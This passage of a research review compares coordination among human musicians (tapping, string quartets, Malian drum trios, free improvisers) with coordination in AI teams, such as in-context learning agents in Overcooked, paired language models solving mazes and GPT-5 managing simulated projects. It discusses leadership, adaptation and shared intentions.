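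People found the task more fluid and felt they had more influence over the character when it adjusted to them, but they also felt more as if they were looking in a mirror. When it ignored them, they felt more as if they were facing another person. The differences were small to moderate and came from questionnaires, but they suggest that people don't always take responsiveness as a sign of a mind, and that a character with its own rhythm may seem more like a person.

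*Virtual Partners Improve Synchronization in Human−Machine Trios* compares groups whose third member was either a computer or a human working with the researchers. Groups kept time more steadily and accurately with the computer. Participants also thought they had synchronized better, felt more in control, and reported stronger social relationships with the computer than with the human. The comparison can't separate the effects of the computer's responsiveness and its regularity, but the table above suggests that both would help.

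These experiments measure how closely people keep time, how strongly each member's timing depends on the others', and how the interaction feels. The machines respond to people by a rule that the researchers chose. The machines do not learn, so when a person gets used to one, only the person has learned.

### Ghosts, frozen agents and learning partners

Most ad hoc teamwork experiments use frozen teammates, which don't learn during the test. These are less rigid than Setzler and Goldstone's ghosts, which play the same notes whatever the live pianist does. A frozen agent usually reacts to what is happening. In Overcooked, for example, a frozen cook will walk around a partner who blocks the way. But it can't change how it reacts. If it always blocks the doorway when it carries onions, it will still do so after a hundred games.

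A ghost has a timing correction gain of zero, a frozen agent has a fixed gain, and a learning partner has a gain that can change. Repp and Keller's participants behaved like frozen agents when the computer was cooperative and like learning partners when it wasn't.

An agent that learns alongside frozen partners has to do all the adapting. This is a reasonable way to isolate one skill, but the agent never encounters a partner that is learning about it at the same time, and it has no reason to make its own behavior easy to learn.

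### Learning during the encounter

An agent that adapts to a stranger has to do it quickly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent improves by changing the numerical settings of its neural network over thousands or millions of attempts, which takes far too long. In-context reinforcement learning keeps those settings fixed after training. The agent instead chooses each move based on a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards, so it should play better as the record grows.

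Researchers train such a network in two main ways. In Algorithm Distillation, they record another agent learning a task, from random play to expert play, and train the network to predict that agent's next action. To predict well, the network has to learn how play improves from game to game, so it should keep improving when it plays a new task by itself. In a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the network sees some experience of a task and learns to predict the best possible action. It uses that experience only to work out what situation it is in, and is not trained to explore.

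Both methods work well for single agents, and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tests whether they carry over to unfamiliar partners. The idea is to treat the partner as part of the environment. Let s be the state of the kitchen, a the agent's action, b the partner's action, and π the partner's way of choosing b from what it can see, o. The chance that the kitchen ends up in state s′ is then

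P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × π(b | o),

where the sum runs over everything the partner might do. If π never changes, the agent can learn this the way it would learn any other rule of the game, and a kitchen with a lazy cook is just a different kitchen. If the partner is learning too, the rule shifts while the agent is working it out. The benchmark therefore keeps every partner fixed, which makes it a test of one-way adaptation only.

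The researchers used OvercookedV2, a version of the cooking game in which each cook sees only nearby squares, the recipe changes after each delivery, and a wrong dish costs points. They trained the networks on records of play with 80 partners that had learned by reinforcement. They then tested the networks with partners that followed hand-written rules, ranging from some that did almost nothing useful to some that could run the kitchen alone. Each test paired a network with one partner for 100 games, which should have been enough time to learn the partner's habits.

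Scores hardly rose over the 100 games. In familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 7.4, while an agent that moved at random also averaged 7.4. In unfamiliar kitchens, the random agent scored highest, with 8.0 points, compared with 2.6 for Algorithm Distillation and 6.9 for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

These averages combine quite different results for different partners. With the most capable partners, both trained agents scored 40 points in four of the six familiar kitchens, but the random agent also scored between 35 and 40 because those partners didn't need help. With the least helpful partners, the trained agents mostly scored zero. In one kitchen they averaged −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored zero. An agent can only lose points by delivering wrong dishes, so the trained agents had probably learned how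 to finish a dish but not how to finish the right one.

The researchers tried to fix this by giving the networks up to 2,000 steps of history (20 games), and in some tests 10,000, which helped somewhat in a few settings. Showing the agents their partners' actions had mixed effects. Larger networks, a different kind of memory and a training method that aimed directly at high scores made little difference. The researchers conclude that the agents played one average way with everybody and weren't working out who their partners were.

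The agents may have struggled partly because the test partners were so unlike the training partners. An agent that had only met partners who had learned the game may have had no useful response to one that barely took part. The networks were also small, with at most 12 layers, and had learned only from cooking records. Large language models can sometimes pick up a partner's habits from the conversation, as the newcomers did when they learned an established pair's code for treating aliens. The benchmark is good evidence against this way of building an adaptable teammate, but not against in-context adaptation to partners in general.

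Setzler and Goldstone's pianists passed the musical equivalent of this test. When they played with a ghost recording, they matched its activity and fitted their harmony to it within a few minutes. They had been improvising for 15 years on average, and had probably spent much of that time with partners who responded to them.

### Adapting to strangers or being easy to learn

An agent that is poor at predicting its partner might do better by making itself predictable. People use this strategy too. In *Making oneself predictable* (Vesper et al., 2011), pairs of people tried to press keys at the same moment, with no rhythm to help them. Their reaction times varied less than when they did the task alone, and the less their times varied, the better they coordinated.

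*Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination*, by Curioni, Vesper and colleagues, bears more directly on whether both partners should adapt. Pairs had to move in time with each other along paths with corners, and in the harder trials, following the path accurately made it difficult to stay together. Pairs who could see each other and had no assigned roles did about as well as pairs in which an assigned leader couldn't see the follower. In the second arrangement, followers sped up, slowed down and cut corners to match leaders who were unresponsive but predictable. Pairs did worse when they had assigned roles and could also see each other, perhaps because a leader who can see the follower is tempted to adjust. The researchers found no difference between the two better arrangements, but they also found no strong statistical evidence that the two were equal.

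There is a fair case for an agent that doesn't adapt, at least when it works with people, because they can learn its habits and what they learn stays true. An agent that keeps changing its behaviour may be right more often and still be harder to work with. For example, a robot might learn that you usually go left and start going right to make room. If you have just learned that it goes left and started going right yourself, you will be in each other's way, even though you both adapted sensibly.

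The argument against a steady partner is that it leaves all the adjusting to the human. In the tapping experiments, people did worse with a metronome than with a computer that corrected a third to a half of the error. The jazz pianists also found it harder to coordinate with partners who ignored them. A steady agent may also be consistently wrong, and someone who has never cooked with a robot before shouldn't have to find out how to work around it.

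Much of this disagreement comes from using "adaptive" both for responding to a partner's actions and for changing the rule behind those responses. Repp and Keller's best computer partners responded to every tap, but always by the same rule. That seems the most promising design for an agent meeting a stranger, and it fits the earlier conclusion that an agent should change its gain slowly. Since people's own gains stay about the same with a cooperative partner, the agent would have a fairly stable target if it did adjust its gain.

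So far the evidence for this comes from machines that keep a beat. A household robot has no single number to set, but it has comparable choices, such as how many times to see a person do something before changing its own plan. Researchers could vary that number and measure how well the team performs over the first few hours. None of the studies above does this with an agent that learns, or compares such an agent with a frozen copy of itself while people get to know both.

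Being steady also works only if the partner adapts. If two agents have settled on different conventions and each waits for the other to switch, they will never coordinate, which is how separately trained agents fail in cross-play.

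## Who leads, who follows and how a start is signalled

When two agents have settled on different conventions, one has to switch while the other stays put. Suppose two robots keep meeting in a doorway and have clashing habits about which side to pass on. If both copy what the other did last time, they swap sides and keep clashing. If each switches with a probability of one half, they get through on the next attempt half the time, so they need two attempts on average. If one always stays and the other always switches, they need only one attempt, but they have to know which of them switches.

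A leader here is a partner the others adjust to more than the leader adjusts to them. Researchers identify the leader of a musical group in several ways, which don't always pick out the same player.

### Measuring who leads

The simplest measure of leadership is who plays earliest. Wing and colleagues recorded two professional quartets, and the first violinist played ahead of the others by an average of 11.7 milliseconds in one and 3.2 milliseconds in the other.

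Leadership can also be measured by who corrects their timing least. The first violinist who played further ahead had an average correction gain of 0.113, compared with 0.208 for her colleagues. In the other quartet, the gains were not reliably different, at 0.231 for the first violinist and 0.226 for the rest. Wing and colleagues call the uneven pattern of correction autocracy and the even one democracy.

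Gains also show how much each player influences the group's timing. Suppose a player with gain a comes in x milliseconds late and her partner, who has gain b, is on time. She moves back towards him in proportion to a, and he moves towards her in proportion to b, so the pair ends up late by x × b/(a + b), which is half of x if the gains are equal. By the same reasoning, the first violinist in the uneven quartet has 0.208 / (0.208 + 3 × 0.113), or 38%, of the influence on the group's timing, and each of her colleagues has about 21%. If she comes in 40 milliseconds late, the quartet settles about 15 milliseconds late, compared with about 8 milliseconds if the viola player is that late. Her real share was probably a little larger, because her colleagues adjusted more to her than to one another, but "autocracy" is still a strong word for that much influence.

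Both quartets played the same notes, so the score alone didn't determine who led. Just before the excerpt, the first violin has a solo tune. In the excerpt it plays the same tune, but all four instruments now play short notes in the same rhythm. Wing and colleagues suggest that only one quartet still treated the passage as a solo.

Researchers can also test whether one player's past timing predicts the other's. They compare one player's intervals with those the other produced a beat later and check whether long intervals tend to follow long ones. *Using Granger Causality to quantify information flow* describes a stricter method, which measures how much one player's past improves a prediction of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. If both players slow down steadily, each one's own past is enough to predict the slowing, so the method identifies neither as the leader. It can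 still wrongly identify a leader when two violinists follow the same conductor. If one reacts faster, her movements will predict the other's even if neither pays attention to the other.

### Telling somebody to lead

In *Synchronization of Timing and Motion*, Goebl and Palmer (2009) paired sixteen pianists, with each pair sharing a keyboard. They told the pianist with the upper part to lead and the other to follow, and later had them swap. The pianists listened through headphones under three conditions. In one, both heard both parts; in another, each heard only their own; and in the third, the follower heard both while the leader heard only their own.

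When both pianists could hear everything, each one's timing intervals followed the other's equally strongly, a beat later. The instruction to lead made no visible difference to this pattern. The adjustment went one way only when the leader couldn't hear the follower. The pianists said afterwards that they generally preferred cooperating to having strict roles.

In the one-way takes, the followers played about 13 milliseconds ahead of the leaders on average, even though only the followers were adjusting. People also tap slightly early when they follow a metronome. So playing first is weak evidence of leading. Who plays first also depends on the parts, because when the pianists couldn't hear each other properly, whoever had more notes to play tended to run ahead.

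When the pianists heard less, their head movements also became more alike, and leaders raised their fingers higher than followers did, except when the follower had the faster part. They may have been trying to communicate by sight, but this didn't make up for the missing sound, since their notes became less synchronized.

In *Body sway reflects leadership in joint music performance*, Chang, Livingstone and colleagues (2017) found a clearer effect of appointing a leader. They secretly made one member of a string quartet the leader and measured how the players swayed. Using Granger causality, they found that leaders influenced the other players more than followers did. The effect held when the players could only hear each other and was larger when they could also see each other.

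The two studies may disagree because one measured body sway, which is slow and tends to follow bars and phrases, while Goebl and Palmer measured single beats. A leader may decide where a phrase broadens and still correct small errors as much as everybody else. Goebl and Palmer's pieces were also short exercises at a fixed tempo, which left a leader little to decide.

Chang and colleagues also found that players rated their performance higher when their sway was more strongly linked overall. That could mean that communication improves the music, or that players respond to one another more when the playing is already going well.

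A leader may also need followers who know what is coming. In *Sensorimotor communication in professional quartets*, Badino and colleagues (2014) disturbed performances in ways meant to force one-way communication from the leader to the other players. The leader's influence fell, and they concluded that leadership rests on sharing information rather than on being the only one who has it.

### One leader for the start and another for the middle

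Timmers, Endo and colleagues (2014), in *Synchronization and leadership in string quartet performance*, recorded one professional quartet playing eight bars of Haydn fifteen times. The first violinist played earliest, about 14 milliseconds ahead of the second violinist and the violist. But the first violinist's timing followed the cellist's a beat later, while the cellist's did not follow the first violinist's. The violist followed the first violinist. The second violinist and the cellist adjusted to each other, as did the second violinist and the violist, more weakly, but no player adjusted to all three others.

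The players were only partly aware of this. Each one estimated how much their own timing depended on each colleague and guessed what the others would report. Their guesses about one another matched the usual view that everyone in a quartet follows the first violin. Their reports about themselves were closer to the measurements, except that the first violinist claimed to depend on hardly anyone. A team asked who leads it may therefore give the traditional answer.

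Before the first note, when there was no sound to adjust to, the first violinist did lead. The first violinist's bow reached its top speed about 0.9 seconds before the note, and the other players' bows reached theirs about 0.5 seconds before it. The speed of the first violinist's preparatory movement accounted for 32% of the variation between takes in the tempo the quartet then played, and the time between the movement and the note accounted for 45%. The other players' movements were less closely related to the tempo.

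The lead passed from one player to another within a few seconds, without anybody announcing it. All fifteen takes were of one passage, by people who had played together for ten years, so strangers might not change leaders as smoothly.

### Drummers who swap parts

A player's influence could come from the player or from the part. To separate the two, Jacoby, Polak and London (2021), in *Extreme precision in rhythmic interaction is enabled by role-optimized sensorimotor coupling*, recorded four professional trios in Mali playing the same piece, "Suku", 72 times in all. In each trio, one drummer played the largely improvised lead part on a jembe. Another played a short accompaniment on a second jembe and wasn't allowed to vary it. The third played the dundun, a drum whose pattern identifies the piece. After every take, the two jembe players swapped parts.

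The drummers played closely together, with a typical asynchrony of 17 milliseconds, compared with 35 for a string quartet measured the same way. How steadily they kept time depended far more on the part than on the person playing it. The drum being played accounted for 56% of the variation in steadiness, the trio for about 16%, and which of the two jembe players had the lead for about 2%.

The parts also determined who adjusted to whom. The other two drummers adjusted most to the unvarying accompaniment, whose player adjusted little in return. The lead drummer and the dundun player adjusted to each other about equally. The lead drummer is in charge artistically, responds to the dancers and usually plays slightly ahead of the beat, so neither status nor playing first showed which drum the others adjusted to most. Sedu Keita, who played in one of the trios, said that accompanists who try to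 listen to the lead drummer "will get lost".

Jacoby and colleagues then simulated performances in which the drums adjusted to one another in other ways, keeping each drum's density and variability the same. The real pattern produced smaller asynchronies than making any one drum the sole leader or having all three adjust equally. Of the three drums, the lead drum was by far the worst sole leader. The best pattern the simulations found was the real one with slightly weaker adjustments.

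Simple arithmetic gives another reason to let the steadiest player have most of the influence but not all of it. Suppose two drummers play together, and the gaps between the lead drummer's notes vary randomly by 20 milliseconds and the accompanist's by 10. Each random slip moves their shared beat by the size of the slip times that player's share of the influence. If the lead drummer's share is w, the shared beat wanders on every note by a typical amount of

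√(w² × 20² + (1 − w)² × 10²).

| Lead drummer's share | Accompanist's share | Typical wander per note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 ms |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 ms |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 8.9 ms |
| 0 | 1 | 10.0 ms |

The beat is steadiest when the erratic player's share is 0.2 rather than zero, because two people's errors partly cancel out. Jacoby and colleagues' simulations instead measured how far apart the drummers were, but they also favour an uneven arrangement without a single leader.

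If the part determines whom to follow, a musician who knows the part can join a new trio already knowing whom to listen to. Jacoby and colleagues didn't test this directly, since each trio recorded together for a whole day. They also studied only one piece, in a studio without dancers.

### Bringing in a partner without speaking

Bishop and Goebl (2017), in *Communication for coordination*, studied how one pianist signals another to start. They formed nine duos of music students. Some knew their partners, but none had performed together. Each duo practised fifteen short passages until both could play them without mistakes. Before each take, only the leader heard a metronome through headphones. The leader then took off the headphones and had to bring the partner in at that tempo without speaking. The pianists faced each other, and cameras tracked markers on their heads and upper bodies.

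A starting signal has to convey both when to start and how fast to play. The leaders did this mainly by nodding. The follower's first note usually came just under one beat after the leader's head acceleration peaked, so the nod marked the beat before the music began, much as a conductor's upbeat does. The point where the head changed direction was a less reliable guide. Even the acceleration peak was fairly imprecise, since only half the followers came in, on average, within a fifth of a beat of the time it predicted.

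Starts were also imprecise. The asynchrony of the first notes had a standard deviation of 0.17 beats, which is nearly 130 milliseconds at 80 beats a minute and several times what skilled players manage once they can hear each other.

To find out which nods are easiest to follow, Bishop and Goebl turned 108 of the leaders' performances into videos of moving dots joined by lines. Ten other musicians watched the videos, heard the leader's part and tapped along from the first note. They came in closer in time to the leader when the nod was larger and when it was smoother, with less abrupt changes in acceleration. They also came in closer to leaders who had conducted or had played a lot in small ensembles.

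The more a nod resembled all the others, the worse musicians were at following it. The researchers had expected typical nods to be easier to follow because people can imagine making them. The result probably comes from the measure of typicality, which gave high scores to flat movements without a distinct shape. These resemble many other nods but are hard to read.

The results from the videos may not carry over to live playing. Together, the measured features explained only 18% of the variation in how closely the musicians came in. Their first taps were also far more scattered than the live partners' first notes, perhaps because they couldn't see the leader's face or hear the leader breathe. In the live duos, experienced pairs were not reliably better at starting together than inexperienced ones, although with only three duos in each group a real difference would have been easy to miss. Pairs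 also didn't start together better when the follower's head moved in time with the leader's.

### Opening a conversation

Davidson and colleagues found in the maze experiments that o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini did better as a pair when o3 wrote the first message. That message gave gpt-4.1-mini what it needed to begin, as a good nod does for a fellow musician.

To test how much the opening mattered, the researchers replaced models partway through. In some runs, a strong model began with a weak one, and after two, four, six or eight messages a second copy of the weak model replaced the strong one. Even one message from o3 helped, though that message couldn't have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only its own half of the maze. In other runs, two weak models began and o3 replaced one of them later. o3 helped less the longer the weak models had already been talking, probably because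 it adopted their habits.

The weaker model also copied o3 when o3 opened, so a convention spread from whichever model went first, whether or not it was a good one. o3 didn't take the lead simply because it was the better model. Even when it could refuse a bad move, o3 and a weak partner couldn't match two copies of o3. In the naming game experiments, the strongest model's word usually won, which suggests that an agent can also lead by changing its own behaviour less than the others do, though this works just as well for an agent that is wrong.

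Grok-3-mini was unusually good at holding its position without being stubborn. In one exchange, its partner wrongly rejected a move and suggested going back. Grok-3-mini recognised the confusion, restated what each of them could see and asked whether the partner agreed. The partner then saw its mistake.

Swapping which model opens is much like Jacoby and colleagues' design, in which the jembe players changed places after every take. Changing parts hardly mattered for the drummers, but the order mattered a good deal for o3 and gpt-4.1-mini. The obvious reason is that both drummers had mastered both parts, while only one of the models was good at opening. Later models may all be good at it, and then the order should matter less.

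### Choosing a role and leading a teammate

Researchers on ad hoc teamwork took up roles and leadership early. In the early 2010s, Genter, Agmon and Stone worked on role-based ad hoc teamwork, in which a newcomer chooses its role based on its own abilities and the roles its teammates have already taken. The newcomer tries to pick the role that adds most to the team's result, which may not be the one it is best at.

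Suppose a kitchen has two choppers, who can each prepare ten meals an hour, and one server, who can serve fifteen. The kitchen produces fifteen meals an hour because the server can't keep up with the choppers. A newcomer who can chop for twenty meals an hour but serve only eight should still serve, because that raises output to twenty, while chopping would leave it at fifteen. To work this out, she needs to know what everybody else is doing. Genter and her colleagues mostly assumed that a newcomer would know this and concentrated on what she should do with the information.

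Agmon and Stone asked how an agent can lead teammates that nobody can reprogram. They considered teammates that choose the best reply to what the others did last. An agent that knows this can steer them by accepting a worse result for a while. For example, suppose the agent and its teammate are cooks who score 5 points a round if they both use the old stove, 10 if they both use the new one and nothing if they use different stoves. Both are using the old one. If the agent switches, they score nothing that round, but the teammate then follows and they score 10 a round from then on. Over three rounds, leading earns them 20 points instead of 15.

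With a stranger, the agent doesn't know how long the partner will take to follow. If the partner takes k rounds, leading earns 10 × (n − k) points over n rounds and staying put earns 5 × n, so leading earns more only if they work together for more than 2k rounds. The agent can find out how long the partner takes by trying to lead, but it needs to decide beforehand when to give up.

### Conductors and managers

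Larger groups often do better with one person in charge of timing. In the phase correction model, as a group grows, each player has more colleagues to track and should correct less towards each one. A conductor gives everybody the same reference. D'Ausilio, Badino and colleagues (2012), in *Leadership in Orchestra Emerges from the Causal Relationships of Movement Kinematics*, recorded the movements of violinists and conductors playing Mozart. Musical experts judged the playing better when the conductors influenced the violinists more and the violinists coordinated less with one another.

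The AI counterpart is an agent that manages other agents. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 as the manager of 20 simulated projects, such as a marketing campaign and a university's accreditation. The workers were AI agents and simulated people, and the tasks in each project depended on one another. One kind of manager read the plan at the start and assigned each task to the worker whose described skills fitted it best. Another reasoned step by step about what to do next and could change the plan, reassign work and send messages.

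| Manager | Reaching the goals | Keeping to the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Decided step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Acted at random | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Assigning everything at the start achieved more of the goals and was faster in 16 of the 20 projects. Deciding step by step took about 47 hours of simulated time on average, partly because later tasks had to wait for people to finish earlier ones. But managers that assigned everything at once followed the project's rules less well, and not much better than managers that acted at random. Assigning at the start worked best for projects with a lot to do, such as launching an airline, while step-by-step managers followed the rules better in projects with many documents and checks.

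The step-by-step managers could also alter the tasks and were limited to 100 actions, so this isn't a clean comparison of fixed and changing roles. GPT-5 is also no longer among the strongest models. Still, the result suggests that being free to reassign work only helps a manager that can tell when to leave people alone.

### When nobody has written the parts

The musical studies support two design ideas to different degrees. The drummers are strong evidence that roles can follow from the task, because the pattern of adjustment stayed with the part when the players changed parts. But roles don't always follow from the task. Two quartets playing the same score divided the lead differently, and Chang and colleagues changed who influenced whom by secretly appointing a leader. The idea that the lead should pass between members has weaker support. Timmers and colleagues found that the lead did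 pass between members of their quartet, but didn't test whether the quartet would have played worse with one leader throughout.

Both ideas are harder to apply in AI because musicians usually learn the roles before they start. A drummer knows to follow the accompaniment. Two agents in a maze have nothing like a melody or a bass line, and neither knows whether its partner is good at mazes. In Masters and colleagues' projects, the manager could read a description of each worker's skills, but strangers may not provide one.

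An agent could look for other signs of who should lead. In the stove example, the leader might be whoever knows that the new stove is better, and in a drum trio it is the steadiest player. Sometimes the leader is a partner that can't change, such as an old program, and the agent has to follow it even if the agent knows a better option. These signs can conflict. A sensible way to begin might be to propose something clear and, if the partner doesn't take it up, follow the partner for a while. Two agents that both do this could still give way at the same moment, so they would need to wait different lengths of time before giving way, perhaps chosen at random.

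The AI studies here tested who should open a conversation and whether a manager should assign work in advance. None made the lead pass between unfamiliar agents partway through a task. Researchers could do this in the maze by giving one agent the better map at the start and the other the better map halfway through. They could compare pairs that are free to change leaders with pairs that must keep the same one, and count the moves before the agent that first had the better map starts following.

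## Playing together without an agreed plan

The drummers and quartet players could pass the lead around because each of them already had a part. In collective free improvisation, musicians begin with no score, chord sequence, fixed roles or conductor, and they don't agree beforehand how the piece will go. They can't fall back on a common style either, as jazz or flamenco players can, according to *Coordinating Free Improvisation* (Saint-Germier and Canonne, 2020). Most free improvisers develop sounds of their own, and they sometimes play with people they have only just met.

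Free improvisations usually fall into sections, each with a settled character, separated by unstable passages. When a section runs out of energy, the players have to leave it and settle into a new one. Many new sections would work, as long as all the players end up in the same one.

Saint-Germier and Canonne give an example from 1991, when the guitarist Derek Bailey played in a quintet with a violinist, a singer, a trombonist and a saxophonist. All five had been playing at full intensity for about a minute and could hardly have kept it up much longer. Bailey then made a contrasting sound with feedback, and the energy dropped. For about twenty seconds the players tried out tremolos, short chords and bits of melody. Then they slowed down and settled for nearly a minute on fragments of melody, mostly from the singer and the violinist, over held notes.

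### Sixteen improvisers and no conductor

Some improvisers doubt that a large group can play together without a plan, because it is hard to hear what most people are playing. Goupil, Saint-Germier and colleagues (2020), in *Musical coordination in a large group without plans nor leaders*, tested this with 16 members of a Paris orchestra known for its long free improvisations. The group played for just over 19 minutes. Right afterwards, each musician watched a video of the performance and moved a slider to show whether, at each moment, they had meant to change the group's music or to support it. The researchers also recorded who was playing at each second. One musician never played, and a technical fault lost the slider data from three others, so the results cover the playing of 15 people and the intentions of 12.

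The researchers used Granger causality, the measure that Chang and colleagues applied to body sway, to test whether the players influenced each other. They averaged the scores for the two directions of influence in each pair, then repeated the calculation with the seconds in scrambled order. For playing and falling silent, the average was 0.195 in the real order and 0.043 in the scrambled order. For intentions, it was 0.189 and 0.045. So what one musician did helped to predict what another would do over the next few seconds.

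Of the 105 pairs of musicians, 37 tended to play at the same time, 27 tended to take turns, and 41 showed no clear pattern. On average, about 60% of the musicians were playing at any moment, and the 15 never all played at the same time. Goupil and colleagues suggest that the musicians limited how many of them played at once so that the music didn't become too crowded.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. If 15 people each played 60% of the time and ignored each other, they would all be playing at once about 1/2,000 of the time (0.6¹⁵), or less than a second in 19 minutes. The share of them playing would vary with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. In the real performance, the standard deviation was 15 points, but it should have been lower than chance if turn-taking had been holding the number of players steady. The musicians may each have played less because the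 orchestra was big, but they could have brought that habit with them.

Scrambling the seconds is also a weak baseline, because it breaks up long stretches of sound and silence, which produce correlations by themselves. The average absolute correlation between two players' activity was 0.10, compared with 0.02 after scrambling. By a rough calculation, two players who ignored each other but typically played or rested for 40 seconds at a time would also reach 0.10. This problem affects the influence scores less, because Granger causality already accounts for each player's own past activity.

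The researchers measured agreement in intentions as the absolute difference between the number of players who wanted to support the music and the number who wanted to change it, divided by the total. If nine want to support it and three want to change it, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. Over the whole performance, agreement was no higher than in the scrambled data (0.598 and 0.599). But the orchestra's artistic director had listened live and divided the performance into eight sections, and agreement averaged 0.61 around the middle of a section and 0.50 around the transitions.

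When the musicians agreed, they nearly always agreed on supporting what the group was doing. So new sections usually began while the players' intentions differed, not because everybody wanted a change, and the players came to agree once the new music was established. This difference in agreement is small and comes from eight sections of one performance. The musicians also reported their intentions after they knew how the music had turned out.

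### What the orchestra already shared

These players already knew one another. The orchestra dated from 2011, and ten of the 16 had belonged to it from the start. Its artistic director described its first improvisations as a "huge mess" that quickly got louder and louder. The members had no plan for a piece, but over the years they had learned how to play in a group that size. They limited how many of them interacted at once, and played continuous sounds or repeated figures that made them easier to predict.

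Players who also worked together outside the orchestra reported more similar intentions, but the effect was small. On a slider from 0 to 1, two players' answers differed by 0.29 on average, and pairs who often played together elsewhere were about 0.05 closer than pairs who never did. Sitting near each other or playing similar instruments made no reliable difference.

### Agreeing on an ending without a word

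Three of the same researchers then worked with people who knew each other less well, in *Emergent Shared Intentions Support Coordination During Collective Musical Improvisations* (Goupil, Wolf and colleagues, 2021). In this study, 21 professional improvisers formed 12 trios, and their average familiarity with their partners was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers studied endings, which are awkward in free improvisation because nothing in the music marks where to stop. The musicians sat in separate booths and heard each other through headphones.

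In the first experiment, each musician pressed a silent pedal when they began looking for an ending. At least two of the three pressed it in 25 of the 48 pieces, on average 28 seconds apart. When the researchers paired presses from different pieces by the same trio, the gap was 47 seconds. This is a better comparison than scrambled seconds because it preserves each trio's usual sense of how long a piece should last. The players' intentions to end converged, but only loosely, and trios whose presses were closer together didn't finish more neatly. Some musicians later said they had forgotten to press the pedal.

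In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the intention to stop by playing a word through the headphones of one, two or all three players about two and a half minutes into a piece. "ME" meant that they should find a good way to stop playing themselves, and "WE" that they should find a good way for the group to stop. On average, players stopped 5.3 seconds before the end of the piece when the word was "WE" and 10.5 seconds before the end when it was "ME".

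Part of that gap comes from players following their instructions, since "ME" tells a player to look after their own part. The players who heard neither word are better evidence. They also stopped closer to their partners when the partners had heard "WE", so the intention seems to have reached them through the music. Goupil and colleagues had expected "WE" to help most when all three players heard it, but the difference between the two words was largest when two players heard them and wasn't statistically reliable with three.

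Musicians may convey an intention without words by repeating themselves, which makes them easy to predict. Forty-seven listeners heard 17-second clips of single musicians and called the playing repetitive 72% of the time after "WE", 61% after "ME" and 50% in clips from before either word. Trios also finished closer together when listeners could tell from the clips that a player wanted to stop.

Trios who knew each other better didn't coordinate their endings better. With only 12 trios, though, the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

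### What two strangers think they played

Schober and Spiro tested whether musicians who can end a piece together without discussing it also agree afterwards about what happened. They interviewed the jazz saxophonist and pianist they had recorded on either side of a barrier, each separately and straight after the session, and an expert listener wrote comments on the recordings. This gave 151 statements, such as "The sax started this performance". Two months later, all three rated how far they agreed with each statement, without being told who had made it.

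Of the 104 statements that the two players made, only eight came from both, and the listener had made all eight as well. The researchers measured agreement in the ratings with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when two people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two players scored 0.28. If they would agree on a third of the statements by chance, that score means they agreed on about 52%.

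The saxophonist and the pianist both agreed more with the listener (0.38 and 0.32, respectively) than with each other. The order reverses if a neutral rating counts as agreeing with whatever the other person said. The players then score 0.50 with each other and slightly less with the listener. Either way, playing the music gave them little or no advantage in understanding what their partner thought of it.

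The researchers asked the players to explain the 35 statements on which they clearly disagreed. The researchers judged that seven disagreements might only be about wording. Another 17 came from different views about how to talk about jazz, since the saxophonist objected to calling any chord wrong or saying for certain what somebody had intended. The other 11 were real differences about the music. The pianist had opened the third performance alone, planning that the two of them would then take turns, but the saxophonist didn't come in when he expected. The pianist thought this performance was the least successful and blamed his own signals, while the saxophonist liked it best.

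Pras, Schober and Spiro repeated the method with free improvisers in *What About Their Performance Do Free Jazz Improvisers Agree Upon?* The pianist Matthew Shipp and an anonymous saxophonist knew each other's work but had never played together. They improvised for 40 minutes, this time able to see each other. They and two other improvisers then rated 302 statements about two excerpts.

The players' kappa was 0.27, almost the same as the jazz pair's. They mostly picked different moments to talk about. They agreed fairly well about negative statements (0.44), usually because both rejected them, but hardly at all about positive ones (0.05). Overall, they agreed with each other slightly more than with either listener, but the difference wasn't consistent across kinds of statement. Two pairs can't show what is typical, but the similarity is striking given how different their music was.

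### Little agreement or deep agreement

One explanation for these results is that musicians need only local agreement to play well together. Pras and colleagues borrow this idea from Herbert Clark's work on conversation, which holds that people need to share only enough understanding for what they are currently doing. Two people can have a good conversation and later disagree about what it was about. Pras and colleagues also describe experiments by Canonne and Garnier in which improvisers marked the moments when they had significantly changed what they were playing. A player's mark matched at least one partner's about two-thirds of the time, but all three members of a trio matched only 37% of the time, and all four members of a quartet 12%. The orchestra's intentions also fit this explanation, since the players agreed more at some moments than at others and the music continued throughout.

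The other explanation is that the players share a great deal but don't mention it in interviews because they take it for granted. The interviewers asked the jazz players about anything notable and about moments when they had trouble playing together, and such questions tend to bring out disagreements. The saxophonist, who objected to so many claims about intention, also said that a "harmonic blueprint" is always running in a player's mind when he plays a tune, and he didn't need to check that the pianist had the same one.

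Canonne and Aucouturier (2016), in *Play together, think alike*, proposed that free improvisers who play together come to share a mental model of improvisation in general, rather than of any particular piece. They asked 19 improvisers from Paris to sort 25 short clips of improvised sound by similarity. Musicians who sorted the clips in similar ways were more likely to have played together. Playing together may make people think alike, or people who think alike may choose to play together. The task tested how the musicians heard sounds, not how they would respond to them in a performance.

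In the experiment on endings, listeners with no experience of free improvisation could tell when a player was looking for a way to stop, but not when a player was looking for a way for the whole group to stop. Experienced improvisers could tell both, so recognising what a partner wants for the group seems to take training.

The two explanations are compatible if we distinguish the musicians' skills from their understanding of a particular piece. Improvisers can play together while disagreeing about what is happening in a piece because they share habits for getting out of trouble. They repeat themselves when they want others to join in, and they support a new idea once it takes hold. All the players in these studies were experienced musicians, and most had spent many years improvising. The evidence therefore shows that skilled people can play together without a shared plan, but we can infer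 very little from it about people, or agents, without that common training. Pairing improvisers from quite separate traditions would be a better test, and none of these studies did that.

### When partners want different things

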